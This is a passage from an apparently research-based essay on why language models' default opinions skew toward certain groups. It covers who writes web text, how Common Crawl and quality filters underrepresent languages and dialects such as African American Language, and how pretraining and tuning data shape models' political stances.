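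The models were worst at matching the most unusual human responses, and combining the output of several models helped little. The fan fiction they missed was more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to use fragmentary prose. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Still, the result suggests that models lose unusual writing first, which would make a minority's customs unlikely to appear by default.

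### Writing with a model's suggestions

Models can also change what people write themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online to complete four short writing tasks in English. They described their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, GPT-4o suggested text whenever they paused, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. They had no way to tell the model where they were from.

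The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans' in content, such as the foods they chose, and in style. Indians who used the suggestions described their own food and festivals in less cultural detail, and more as a Western outsider would.

The groups were small, and people paid by the task may accept suggestions that they would reject in a letter to a friend. The experiment can't show whether the participants kept writing this way afterwards. But their knowledge of India didn't fully keep the model's default out of their writing. If people publish text like this, later models could learn from it as an example of how Indians write.

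## Who wrote the training text

For someone's views to reach a base model, that person has to be online and write something public. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, then has to find the page, and the page has to pass the developers' filters. Each step excludes some groups more than others.

### Who is online

The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. A year earlier, ITU (2025) estimated the share at 88% to 93% in Europe, the Americas and a group of former Soviet states, 77% in Asia-Pacific, 70% in the Arab states and 36% in Africa.

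The gap in internet use between rich and poor countries is much wider than the gaps by sex or age. In high-income countries, 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a report on the latest figures by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The share is 79% for men and 74% for women, and 82% for city dwellers and 63% for people in the countryside.

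Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and, at these rates, about a tenth of the world's internet users. Its share of the text that models learn from seems to be much smaller, so lack of internet access can't be the whole explanation.

### Countries and languages in Common Crawl

Most open collections of training text draw mainly on Common Crawl, whose October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of the site's address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026, African endings account for 0.61% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and European ones for 29.7%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because another 45% of pages use .com or .net, which people anywhere can register. Most American sites use .com, so North American endings account for only 1.6% of pages.

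The evidence on language is clearer. In *M-GATE*, a test of models' language skills, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) list the number of speakers of 30 languages and each language's share of pages in one of Common Crawl's 2026 archives. In the table, a language's share of people is its number of speakers, including second-language speakers, divided by a world population of 8.3 billion. A 1 in the last column means that a language's share of pages equals its share of people.

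| Language | Share of people | Share of pages | Pages relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 41.06% | 2.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 13% | 4.99% | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.66% | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| German | 1.6% | 5.98% | 3.7 |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.72% | 3.8 |
| Tamil | 1.0% | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Tagalog | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0.01 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.16% | 0.003% | 0.02 |
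| Czech | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.5 |

English has by far the most pages, but Czech, Japanese and German have more pages per speaker. Czech has more pages than Arabic, which has 37 times as many speakers. The languages with the most text per speaker are mostly those of rich countries, including one non-Western country, Japan. This fits the earlier finding that models' survey answers are closer to those of people in rich countries.

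Several of the world's most widely spoken languages make up very little of Common Crawl. *Babel* (2025) reports shares of 0.2% for Hindi, which has 700 million speakers, 0.1% for Bengali and 0.008% for Swahili. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) puts the combined share of six major Indian languages at about 0.5%.

These shares don't translate directly into shares of people. Many Indians and Filipinos write online in English, so some of the English text is theirs. The software that labels each page's language also tends to miss languages in non-Latin scripts. Models learn from tokens rather than pages, and counting tokens changes the shares somewhat. In *MuBench* (2025), which counts tokens in three older archives, Chinese makes up 6.3% and Hindi 0.31%. None of these corrections nearly closes the gap for Hindi.

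### Is the web skewed, or the crawl?

Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates only about 20% in its *WWW State of Multilingualism*. Part of the difference comes from how they count multilingual sites. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, and a count that gives each site a single language misses the rest.

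If OBDILCI is right, English's share of Common Crawl is about twice its share of the web. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

Its statistics also show how much a crawler's choices can affect which countries' pages are collected. British addresses fell from 1.75% of pages in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. Brazilian and Australian addresses also fell by about half in 2023 and then recovered. People in three countries are unlikely to have halved their writing for a year, so the change almost certainly came from the crawl. A model trained mainly on the 2023 archives would therefore have had fewer Brazilian pages in its training data.

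Common Crawl now asks speakers of other languages to suggest sites for the crawler to start from. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses (Common Crawl, 2025). Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the list is tiny compared with archives of billions of pages.

### What developers choose from the crawl

Developers can correct the language mix or make it more lopsided. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) found in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English makes up 57% of the volume of language-labeled text on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets. That is more than English's share of Common Crawl and about three times its share of speakers.

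Developers of open models differ widely in how much non-English text they train on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that multilingual text made up 8% of the training mix for Meta's Llama 3 models, and that most of the rest was general English text, mathematics and code. *Apertus* (2025) reports that about 40% of the training mix for a Swiss model built to serve many languages was in languages other than English.

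That 40% is split unevenly among languages. In FineWeb-2, the main source of Apertus's non-English web text, Russian has 13.3% of the documents, Chinese 12.7% and German 9.4%, while Standard Arabic has 1.3%. For 20 languages that they considered high-resource (having plenty of available text), including German, Apertus's developers kept only the 10% or 33% of documents that scored highest for quality. They sampled documents in the other languages, such as Icelandic, at random.

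Developers can also show a model some text more often than the rest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the model was trained an average of 3.4 times on its Wikipedia text and 2.9 times on a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It saw less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. A sentence from the Reddit collection therefore appeared in training nearly seven times as often, on average, as one from Common Crawl, so people who voted on Reddit influenced what GPT-3 learned even if they wrote none of the text.

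### The people behind the pages

Much of the web consists of small businesses describing themselves. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked the sites in Common Crawl by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. The least connected 99% of sites hold about 70% of the pages with substantial text. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A model can learn a good deal about trades such as roofing from these pages, but they rarely discuss abortion or children's duties to their parents.

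The people who write for forums, encyclopedias and news sites are a narrower group than internet users. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. It also cites surveys in which only 9% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Journalists are older and more educated. In a 2013 survey by Willnat and Weaver, 92% of American journalists had a college degree and 38% were women.

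These surveys are old, and they count people rather than words. A few very active users can write most of a forum's text, so the skew in the text could be larger or smaller than the skew among users. Still, the surveys suggest that there is no single "internet population" behind the training text. More text from Reddit would add young men's views, and more news would add those of middle-aged graduates.

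AI writes or edits a growing share of web text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained such text, compared with almost none before 2022. They analyzed 5.1 million pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share was higher in English than in other languages. It was also higher on the least connected sites (27.5%) than on the most connected (11.6%), so a developer who takes more text from small sites to include more ordinary people will also take in more text from earlier models.

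### Whose writing the filters remove

Raw web text contains a lot of spam and pornography, so developers filter it. C4, a widely used English corpus made from Common Crawl in 2019, left out every page containing a word on a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this rule to see what it had removed. They grouped a sample of the removed pages by subject and found that only about a third were mainly sexual. Pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people were among the most likely to be removed.

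A classifier trained on Twitter posts estimated the variety of English on each page. The word list removed 42% of pages labeled African American English, compared with 6% of those labeled White-aligned English.

Later filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. GPT-3's filter favored web pages that looked like Wikipedia, books or the pages upvoted on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers, which are similar in genre but come from very different places. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. The filter's scores didn't correlate with a news source's factual accuracy or a book's literary acclaim, so the filter seems to have measured style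 and subject more than merit.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million pages from around the world on which website creators describe themselves, and extracted their interests, occupations and locations. It then ran ten filters on the sites. Some of the quality filters selected mainly by subject matter, so they favored people in certain occupations. Filters meant to remove non-English pages sometimes removed English pages from particular parts of the world. But people who write an "about me" page are often selling their services, so the study provides little evidence about people who only post on forums.

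Filters have since moved from matching word lists and Wikipedia's style towards predicting which text will make a model more useful. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a language model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. The filter for the DCLM-Baseline corpus favors pages that resemble instructions for chatbots or popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Models trained on text filtered in these ways score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a diary or an argument about a local election may have little educational value and still be the best evidence of what its author thinks.

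### African American Language in 12 corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language in more detail. This variety of English, which many but not all African Americans use, has its own grammatical rules. For example, it allows "he at home" where mainstream English requires "he is at home". The researchers ran the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues on 12 mostly English corpora, using samples of the four largest.

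| Corpus | Documents labeled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 0.0009% |

RedPajama's 0.007% is 7 documents in 100,000. The researchers treated FineWeb-Edu separately, as an example of very strict filtering. It is a filtered version of FineWeb, and its share is about 30 times lower than FineWeb's.

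Even these small figures may be too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked some of the C4 documents. They found features of the language in only 45% of those to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

The shares suggest that a model is trained on very little of the English many African Americans speak among themselves. They don't measure how much of the text African Americans wrote, because they leave out what African Americans wrote in mainstream English.

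Much of the training text in the language isn't ordinary speech. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with real features of the language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem human-written, and others came from companies imitating the language in advertising.

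The annotators also judged 24.5% of the texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a model to produce. I would put less weight on these two figures, because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, and about appropriateness only slightly more often than chance. They agreed much better about whether a native speaker had written a text.

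Deas and colleagues then compared how 16 automated filters scored pages in African American Language and pages in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to the pages in African American Language. But the researchers chose those pages because a classifier rated them at least 80% likely to be in African American Language, and annotators had found features of the language in fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. Some filters may therefore have been rejecting lists of rappers' names, and the same problem could affect the earlier result about C4's word list.

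A second test avoided this problem by using text of known origin. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations between speakers of the language than their tweets or than hip hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, though, so the filters have few to keep. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Text about a group and text by it

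A model can learn something about Ethiopia from an Ohio travel writer's article on an Ethiopian coffee ceremony, but the opinions in the article, such as which customs are charming or odd, are those of someone from Ohio. An Ethiopian who complains online about taxes may never mention Ethiopia, but still adds an Ethiopian's view to what the model learns about taxes.

People also leave out what their readers already know. A Gujarati writing for other Gujaratis has no reason to explain that khakhra is a snack, while an outsider may explain it and get it wrong. A corpus with plenty of text about a group but little by it could therefore produce a model that can describe the group's best-known customs when asked, but whose default answers reflect almost none of the group's own views. The steering experiments showed roughly this pattern, although none of them traced it to who wrote the training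 text.

Text in a group's language isn't necessarily written by that group either. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified state media as the source of 17.8% of FineWeb-2's pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Most of these pages come from outlets under government control. The shares are only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. A developer who adds more Uyghur text to give Uyghurs a greater say may be adding the views of a government that many of them fear.

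Models' descriptions of places may also reflect outsiders' views. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers labeled the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions most often mentioned culture were Western, while seven of the ten whose descriptions most often mentioned the economy were in Africa or Asia. The researchers see the same pattern in Western news coverage, which has long presented Africa in terms of poverty and development.

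In a second test, Qadri and colleagues asked for travel recommendations 280 times, and the model never suggested a city in West, Central or East Africa. For northern Europe it suggested only London. Part of this could reflect where tourists go, since popular destinations attract more writing. The researchers didn't examine the training text, but they note that African writers have published much richer accounts of their cities. Those accounts may have been missing from the training text, or too rare in it to affect the model's answers.

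### What nobody outside the companies can check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training text of their main models, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from each country, which filters the companies use or how often they repeat a source. For this reason, Deas and colleagues included open corpora that imitate commercial ones, but outsiders can't check how closely they match.

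Companies also use text that no public crawl contains, such as licensed books and news archives, and text written by other models. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40% of the 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. The values in synthetic text depend partly on the model that wrote it and the instructions it received, so they are hard to infer from statistics about internet users.

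Publishing the corpora would help with only some of these questions. Researchers can count languages and addresses in an open corpus and estimate dialects. But a web page seldom includes its author's age, income or religion, so researchers can't count how many authors are poor, devout or over 65, and the companies probably can't either.

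## Whether models' opinions follow their training text

Some developers publish the text they train their models on. Researchers can then estimate which opinions that text contains and check whether the model expresses the same ones. They can also train a model on text they choose and see how its answers change, which is better evidence of what causes a model's opinions.

### Political documents in open corpora

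Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training text of OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap. They randomly sampled 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each corpus, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They did the same with two sets of tuning data for OLMo 3.

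| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, first tuning stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
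| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, second tuning stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93% of the documents in each set were neutral, and most of the neutral ones were not about politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly two to one in pretraining text and by four to six to one in tuning data.

These ratios may understate the skew. On news articles labeled by people, the two models correctly classified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often classified the ones they missed as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, which doesn't depend on a model's classifications. Articles from left-leaning outlets were again more common in the three pretraining corpora they checked.

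### Comparing text and models on eight policies

The number of left-leaning documents doesn't tell us how a model will answer a question about childcare or immigration. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 mini label whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, including an expanded welfare state and restrictive migration. They scored each corpus's stance on a policy as

(S − O) / (S + O)

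where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. With 300 documents in favor and 100 against, the score would be 0.5. On 200 documents that people had labeled, GPT-5.4 mini's labels had an F1 score of 0.81. The task is partly subjective, since the two annotators agreed closely about environmental protection but only moderately about financial policy.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers took 239 statements from websites that help Europeans choose a party, such as that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Each model answered 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, so a single odd phrasing could have little effect. A model's stance on a statement is its average answer, also on a scale from −1 to 1.

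Across the eight policies, the correlation between opinions in the training text and the model's opinions was 0.91 to 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model, 0.93 to 0.96 for its tuned versions and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers. The average was 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons it includes involve OLMo 3.

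Eight policies are very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between OLMo 3's base model and its main corpus runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

A shared lean to the left is also nearly enough to produce a high correlation. Four of the policies are typically left-wing, and the other four are more often right-wing. Suppose a corpus scores 0.5 on each left-wing policy and −0.5 on each right-wing one, while a model scores 0.9 and −0.1. The correlation is 1, although the model's positions are quite different from the corpus's. The result is good evidence that models lean the same way as the text, but weak evidence that they copy its balance of opinion on each issue.

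The four pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon2's text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues therefore describe the link as an association and don't claim that the text caused the models' stances. Still, most of the corpora were close to evenly divided on law and order, and most of the models had only a weak stance on it, which fits a causal link.

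### Closer to the corpus than to the public

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of survey respondents and those in training data. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In one, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court that states can't prohibit in-person worship during a pandemic.

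Xu's team asked eight tuned models the same questions and collected 30 answers per case from each. They then searched five public corpora for keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

Two of the models were tuned versions of an early OLMo model. Their answers correlated with their own pretraining corpus at 0.63 and 0.57, significantly more than with the answers of the human groups. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training text and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two older models were exceptions, with BLOOMZ matching none of the corpora significantly and T0 matching only the public.

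The OLMo models are the most informative, because they are the only ones in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus examined. But most of the other models also correlated significantly with three of the corpora, whether or not they had trained on them, so it is hard to separate one corpus's influence from that of web text in general. Llama 3 70B was also used to judge the documents as well as being one of the models tested, which could have made its match look closer. Documents written after a ruling may describe it as settled law, so if a model repeats them, its answers could reflect legal knowledge more than political opinion.

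### Western content in Arabic text

The previous studies mostly concern English text, but *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) examined models in Arabic. It found that even models trained only on Arabic often don't favor Arab culture. The title refers to models that suggested alcoholic drinks despite an Arabic prompt that mentioned Islamic prayer.

The researchers collected 250 Arabic tweets that called for something Arab, such as a dish made with "my Arab cooking skills", and replaced the dish, name or place with a blank. They then compared the probabilities that 16 models gave to Arab and Western options for the blank. Each model's score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which it gave the Western option the higher probability. Because the tweets called for Arab options, an ideal score would be close to 0%, but most models scored between 40% and 60%, including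 models trained only on Arabic.

These scores suggest that the models mostly ignored the context. A model choosing at random would score 50%, and the models scored about the same with or without cultural cues in the prompt. The scores therefore don't show a strong preference for Western culture, although the models trained on several languages tended to score higher than the Arabic-only ones.

Naous and colleagues then looked for a cause in six Arabic corpora. They trained a very simple model on each. These models predict a word by counting what followed the previous three words in the corpus, so they can reflect only that corpus. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia scored as the most Western, followed by those trained on international news and web pages, while those trained on local news and tweets scored lowest. Much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, so a developer who favors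 it for its quality may make a model's defaults more Western without adding any English.

### When the problem is the word

The amount of Western content isn't the only possible cause. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, translated the test into English and greatly expanded it. One task was to find the name of a place, person or dish in a passage. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

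| | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

The model was much worse at recognizing Arab places and women's names in Arabic, but the gaps nearly vanished in English. If the model simply lacked information about Arab culture, it should have had trouble in both languages.

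Word frequency explains part of this. Models did badly on Arab names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large Arabic web corpus and improved as names became more common, but their accuracy fell again for names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these very common names are also everyday words. "Makloube", for example, is a dish and also means "flipped". Even the largest models recognized only about 70% of the common Arab place names that double as ordinary words, compared with nearly 90% of those that don't. Western names spelled in Arabic letters seldom double as ordinary words.

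Other languages that use the Arabic script also contribute to models' errors. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks the same as the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab names that were common in these languages.

Tokenization makes it harder for models to tell a town's name from an ordinary word with the same spelling. A very common word usually becomes a single token, so the model receives the same symbol for both meanings. Rarer names are split into several tokens. Accuracy was lowest for single-token place names, especially those with a second meaning, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worst on single-token names.

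Naous and Xu measured how well models handle names, not their values. Still, their results show that some apparent Western bias comes from difficulty in reading Arabic, which more Arabic text wouldn't necessarily fix. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also struggled to choose Arab food and drinks when the prompts were in English.

### More pretraining on partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested whether text can change a model's politics. The researchers gave extra pretraining to two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which learns to fill in missing words). They trained separate copies of each model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, using six corpora of similar size. They then gave each copy the Political Compass Test, which scores it from −10 to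 10 on a social and an economic scale.

The models' opinions generally shifted toward those in their training text. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative side) to −3.03 (liberal side). On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, while news text changed it by 0.64. Longer training on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

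Since the copies differed only in their extra text, the experiment is evidence that the text caused their positions to shift. But rewording the questions can also move a model's position on this test, so the smaller shifts may be noise, though a change of six points is harder to explain that way.

The text also affected how well the models detected hate speech. The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa for this task using the same examples of hate speech. On hate speech against LGBTQ people, the version previously trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2, slightly higher than the 88.4 scored by the version previously trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

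Both models are tiny by current standards and already had political leanings when the experiment began. The experiment therefore shows that text can shift a model's opinions during this kind of training, but not how much of a modern model's political lean came from its original corpus.

### What example answers teach

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through tuning in *Value Drifts*. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they trained some copies of the models on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and others on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed.

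Training on WildChat made the smaller Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of neutral answers but raised that of supportive ones by 15 points. The models were following the examples in these datasets, neither of which was designed to teach political values. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

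The second stage used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. With two popular datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found "minimal to no value drift". That seems too strong, because on one dataset two of the three training methods raised supportive answers about climate change by 20 and 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced for immigration. Most of the other changes were smaller.

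The researchers give a good reason why preference training often has little effect on opinions. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length, so they give little information about which position to favor. To test this, the researchers created pairs in which one answer supported something and the other opposed it.

With these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards them. Another method, PPO, hardly changed the model's position in either case, probably because it penalizes moving far from the model it started with.

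*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) also shows that the data matters. It tracked two OLMo models through the same sequence of tuning stages. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning and then jumped during DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. The Instruct model's DPO data ranked chat replies, while the Think model's contrasted strong and weak reasoning. Preference training can therefore be the decisive stage for some values, if the paired responses differ in those values.

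### How tuning exaggerates a majority

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varied the balance of opinion more precisely. The researchers chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They wrote 25 rewordings of each question for training and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

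They tuned three base models on these mixtures in five ways. One was supervised fine-tuning alone. The other four added DPO, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO has a model produce several answers and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The researchers then measured agreement with the first group as

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats and the model then sided with them on 90 questions and with Republicans on 10, its agreement would be 0.9, so training would have amplified the imbalance by 0.2. (The figures are invented.)

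All five methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. The amplification remained when the researchers used the full answer distributions, so it did not come only from counting each model's most likely answer. It was weakest for the two sequences ending in GRPO. It was also much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

The lean also spread to questions the models hadn't been trained on, though less strongly. A few partisan answers about taxes might therefore change how a model answers questions about schools. Adding unrelated tasks to the training data didn't prevent the amplification.

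Removing a political lean can be harder than creating one. The researchers made versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought all of them back to balance. With DPO, an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some versions trained with GRPO couldn't regain balance with any mixture.

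A model can also pass on its political lean to another model without stating any political opinions. Researchers had partisan versions of Llama answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's side in every comparison, even when the two came from different model families. This makes it more plausible that Chinese models acquired American leanings by training on American models' output, since that output needn't have mentioned politics. But the teachers' leanings were deliberately strong, and the students were very small.

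### When stereotypes appear

These tuning experiments all start from a finished base model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It measured stereotyping with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

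OLMo 2 1B's preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was also gaining basic language skills, and then changed little, even during tuning. The model tended to favor stereotyped wording more when the words involved often appeared together in its training text, and this relationship emerged during the same early period.

The study also compared 25 models that differed in their pretraining text and found that changing the text had only modest effects. In five models trained on different mixtures of two corpora, scores on one test ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, with no steady trend as the mixture changed. Removing Reddit from the training text reduced gender stereotypes on both tests, but racial stereotypes rose on one and fell on the other. The corpora may contain similar stereotypes, so very different text could have a larger effect.

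Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining. That may be right for stereotypes, but opinions could behave differently. A model can learn that people often write "lazy" after "Italy is known for being full of" and still disagree with the stereotype when a user asks about it. Tuning could easily change the model's reply without changing the association, which would explain why Yahia and colleagues found that tuning had little effect in their study, while it had a large effect in Bhatia and colleagues' study.

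### Pretraining or tuning

The causal evidence is strongest for tuning. When researchers start with the same base model and change the example answers it is tuned on, its opinions change quickly and in the expected direction. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but developers have made both left-wing and right-wing chatbots, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to a few laboratory set-ups.

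Feng and colleagues showed that pretraining a model on additional partisan text can shift its opinions. The evidence that the original corpus gave today's models their political lean is mostly correlational. Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, is closer to an experiment. Its answers about God and national pride were very different from those of modern models, though differences in tuning could account for some of the gap.

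A 2023 study found that OpenAI's base models resembled moderates and people on low incomes, while its tuned models resembled other groups of Americans. The base models' resemblance was probably an artifact, because they spread their answers almost evenly across the options. If so, tuning either gave the models a new lean or strengthened one that their scattered answers had hidden, rather than replacing one group's views with another's.

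Results from OLMo 3 support the second possibility. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions, though its stance wasn't statistically significant on two of the eight policies. Tuning mainly changed the strength of the lean, and the tuning data were more one-sided than the pretraining text. The base models Rozado tested also leaned mildly left, and the chatbots leaned further left.

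Recent base models are an imperfect test, however, because tuned chatbots may have written much of the web text they learn from. Pythia avoids this problem because its corpus predates ChatGPT. That corpus had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining corpora, so chatbots can't have created the skew in the text. But Pythia also matched its text least closely, and it slightly favored restrictive migration policies.

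The most likely explanation is that pretraining gives a model a weak lean toward certain opinions, which tuning then strengthens, redirects or hides, depending on the examples. A better test would train several models from scratch on text with different balances of opinion, tune them all on identical data, and compare their opinions before and after tuning. If tuning removed the differences, developers could correct for a skewed corpus with well-chosen tuning examples. Otherwise, they would need to change the corpus itself.

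## How next-token training weights people by how much they write

In the ideal case, we can predict what balance of opinion a base model will learn before training it, because the balance follows from the loss that training minimizes.

### From the training loss to a weighting rule

Let c be a context, such as the earlier example "In my view the death penalty is", and let a be a possible continuation, such as "wrong". In the training text, a share p(a|c) of the places where c occurs continue with a. The model gives that continuation a probability of q(a|c). Its average loss over those places, known as the cross-entropy, has two parts:

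−Σₐ p(a|c) log q(a|c) = −Σₐ p(a|c) log p(a|c) + Σₐ p(a|c) log [p(a|c) / q(a|c)]

The first part is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. The second part is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the text's frequencies, so the loss is lowest when q(a|c) = p(a|c). Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that this is the only optimal solution for each context that occurs in the corpus.

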